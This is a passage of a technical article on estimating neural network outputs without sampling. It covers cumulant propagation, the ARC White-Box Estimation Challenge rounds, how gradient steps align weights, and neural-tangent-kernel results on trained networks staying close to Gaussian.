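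Some estimators for linear networks also work without random weights. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report an estimator for the output covariance of a composition of linear operators that beats sampling by a logarithmic factor even in the worst case. They had conjectured that such a speedup is possible for every computation with a random input, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample.

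### Great depth

The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, while that of sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of one run, its mean squared error is at most

c_K (L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers in this formula and c_K depends only on the order K. They reached this form by a heuristic argument, and their measurements at width 256, with up to 12 hidden layers, roughly follow it. In deep, narrow networks, a higher order can even increase the error, as with the Edgeworth expansions.

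The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran with the contest platform AIcrowd, tested this regime in 2026. Entrants had to estimate average unit outputs in random ReLU networks within a fixed number of operations, using any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that their own methods break down as depth grows and that they were confident of large improvements.

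According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the organisers kept the width at 256 after the warm-up but raised the number of layers from 8 to 32. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, which is enough for about 65,000 runs. Each run takes about 4.2 million operations, counting multiplications and additions separately.

The best-performing methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports. The organisers therefore made the next networks wider and shallower, to make cumulant methods more competitive. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs, for which plain sampling has a relative mean squared error of 0.000015. For comparison, the conjectured error of a third-order method, leaving out the unknown constant c_3, is:

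| Round | Width | Layers | L/n | (L/n)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.000031 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 0.0020 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.0000038 |

In Phase 1, this figure is about 130 times the sampling error. Getting (L/n)^K below the sampling error would require sixth-order cumulants. At width 256 there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sixth-order cumulants, and even the factorised method would need roughly a thousand times the budget. By the same estimate, third-order cumulants are enough in Phase 2.

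### How training aligns the weights

The guarantees for cumulant propagation assume independent weights. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, and even very small changes to the weights can matter if they are aligned.

A sum of n independent terms, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, typically has size about √n. If all the terms have the same sign, the sum has size n. At width n = 10,000, matching signs therefore give a sum of size 10,000 instead of about 100.

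In a layer y = Wx with independent weights of size 1/√n and inputs x_j of size 1, the components of y are also of size 1. A step of gradient descent on this input changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The changes within a row therefore either all have the same signs as the corresponding components of x or all have the opposite signs.

Suppose the step is ΔW = sxᵀ/n, where every component of s is ±1 and |x|² = n. Its entries are of size 1/n, but

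ΔW x = s|x|²/n = s,

so the sum of every unit changes by 1. Changes of the same size with independent random signs would alter each sum by only about 1/√n.

At width 10,000, the initial weights are around 0.01 and the aligned step changes them by around 0.0001, or 1 per cent. This still changes the layer's response to x by as much as the initial response. For an unrelated input u, x·u is only of order √n, so the response changes by about 1/√n. After a ReLU layer, however, the vectors for different inputs have large positive inner products, so a step on one input also changes the responses to others.

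Such a change is hard to see in the matrix. In the example, it increases the average squared weight by about 0.01 per cent. The only nonzero singular value of ΔW is 1, while those of the initial matrix range from 0 to about 2. By a standard result, adding a rank-one matrix with singular value θ to such a Gaussian matrix leaves the largest singular value near 2 unless θ exceeds 1. If it does, an outlier appears near θ + 1/θ, for example at 2.5 for θ = 2. The weights and singular values of a trained matrix can therefore look random even though training has changed what the layer does to particular inputs.

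### Trained networks with one hidden layer

A network can still be close to Gaussian after training if the hidden units barely change. Take a network with one hidden layer and output

f(x) = [v_1 φ(z_1) + ... + v_n φ(z_n)]/√n,

where the v_k are independent standard Gaussians at the start. For a squared-error loss, a gradient step on one example with learning rate η changes v_k by ηrφ(z_k)/√n, where r is the target minus the output. Including the factor 1/√n in front, each output weight changes by order 1/n. These changes are aligned with the φ(z_k), so together they change the output by ηr times the average of φ(z_k)², which is of order 1. The weights into the hidden layer change too, but each z_k moves by only about 1/√n.

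The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its weight changes. Define k(x, x') as the inner product of the derivatives of f(x) and f(x') with respect to all the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel, which is nearly constant during training in such a wide network and nearly the same for every random start. For training in continuous time t on a single example x_1 with target y_1, the output is approximately

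f_t(x) = f_0(x) + [k(x, x_1)/k(x_1, x_1)] (1 − e^(−k(x_1, x_1)t)) (y_1 − f_0(x_1)).

The initial outputs f_0(x) and f_0(x_1) are jointly Gaussian in the limit, so the trained output is Gaussian too. Training shifts its mean from zero towards the data.

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the error of this approximation for any finite training set. At a fixed input and training time, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the trained output and its Gaussian limit is at most of order

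log(n)/n.

The activation function and its derivative must be bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU. The limiting kernel must also be invertible on the training inputs, and the network must be wide enough for the data.

The bound contains a term that grows like t⁸, but choosing a larger constant can make this term negligible for training times up to any fixed power of the width. The theorem does not cover unlimited training. Before training, the best known rate for the squared distance is of order 1/n² under similar conditions, so Mosig García and colleagues think a sharper estimate may be possible.

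In one experiment, 10,000 networks were trained on a single example at each of several widths from 2 to 256. The measured distance between the distribution across networks and the Gaussian fell roughly as a power of the width. As at initialisation, these distributions describe networks with different random starts, not one trained network with varying inputs.

The theorem also covers a limited kind of training. Mosig García and colleagues cite a result that infinitely wide networks with this scaling cannot learn features, meaning training does not change what their hidden units respond to. They suggest the t⁸ term may reflect a transition to feature learning, but they do not know whether the term is sharp.

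### Estimating the average output after training

Alignment also undermines cumulant propagation, which relies on high-order cumulants having little effect on later layers. Suppose an algorithm ignores the k-th cumulants of different units, each of size κ. The next layer's k-th cumulants are sums of about n^k such terms, each multiplied by k weights of size 1/√n. If the weights are independent, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is of order κ. If the products of weights have the same signs as the cumulants they multiply, the sum can reach κn^(k/2). For fourth cumulants at width 256, full alignment would amplify the ignored terms by a factor of about 65,000.

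The Alignment Research Center therefore expects that an algorithm for trained networks would have to track specific high-order cumulants. It proposes giving the algorithm extra information about which cumulants matter and updating this information after every gradient step. Another idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The long-term aim is to estimate the probability of rare, dangerous behaviour that sampling would miss.

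Wu and colleagues tested the existing method in a small training experiment. They used gradient descent on the estimated average loss to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent at a comparable number of operations per step. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it trains.
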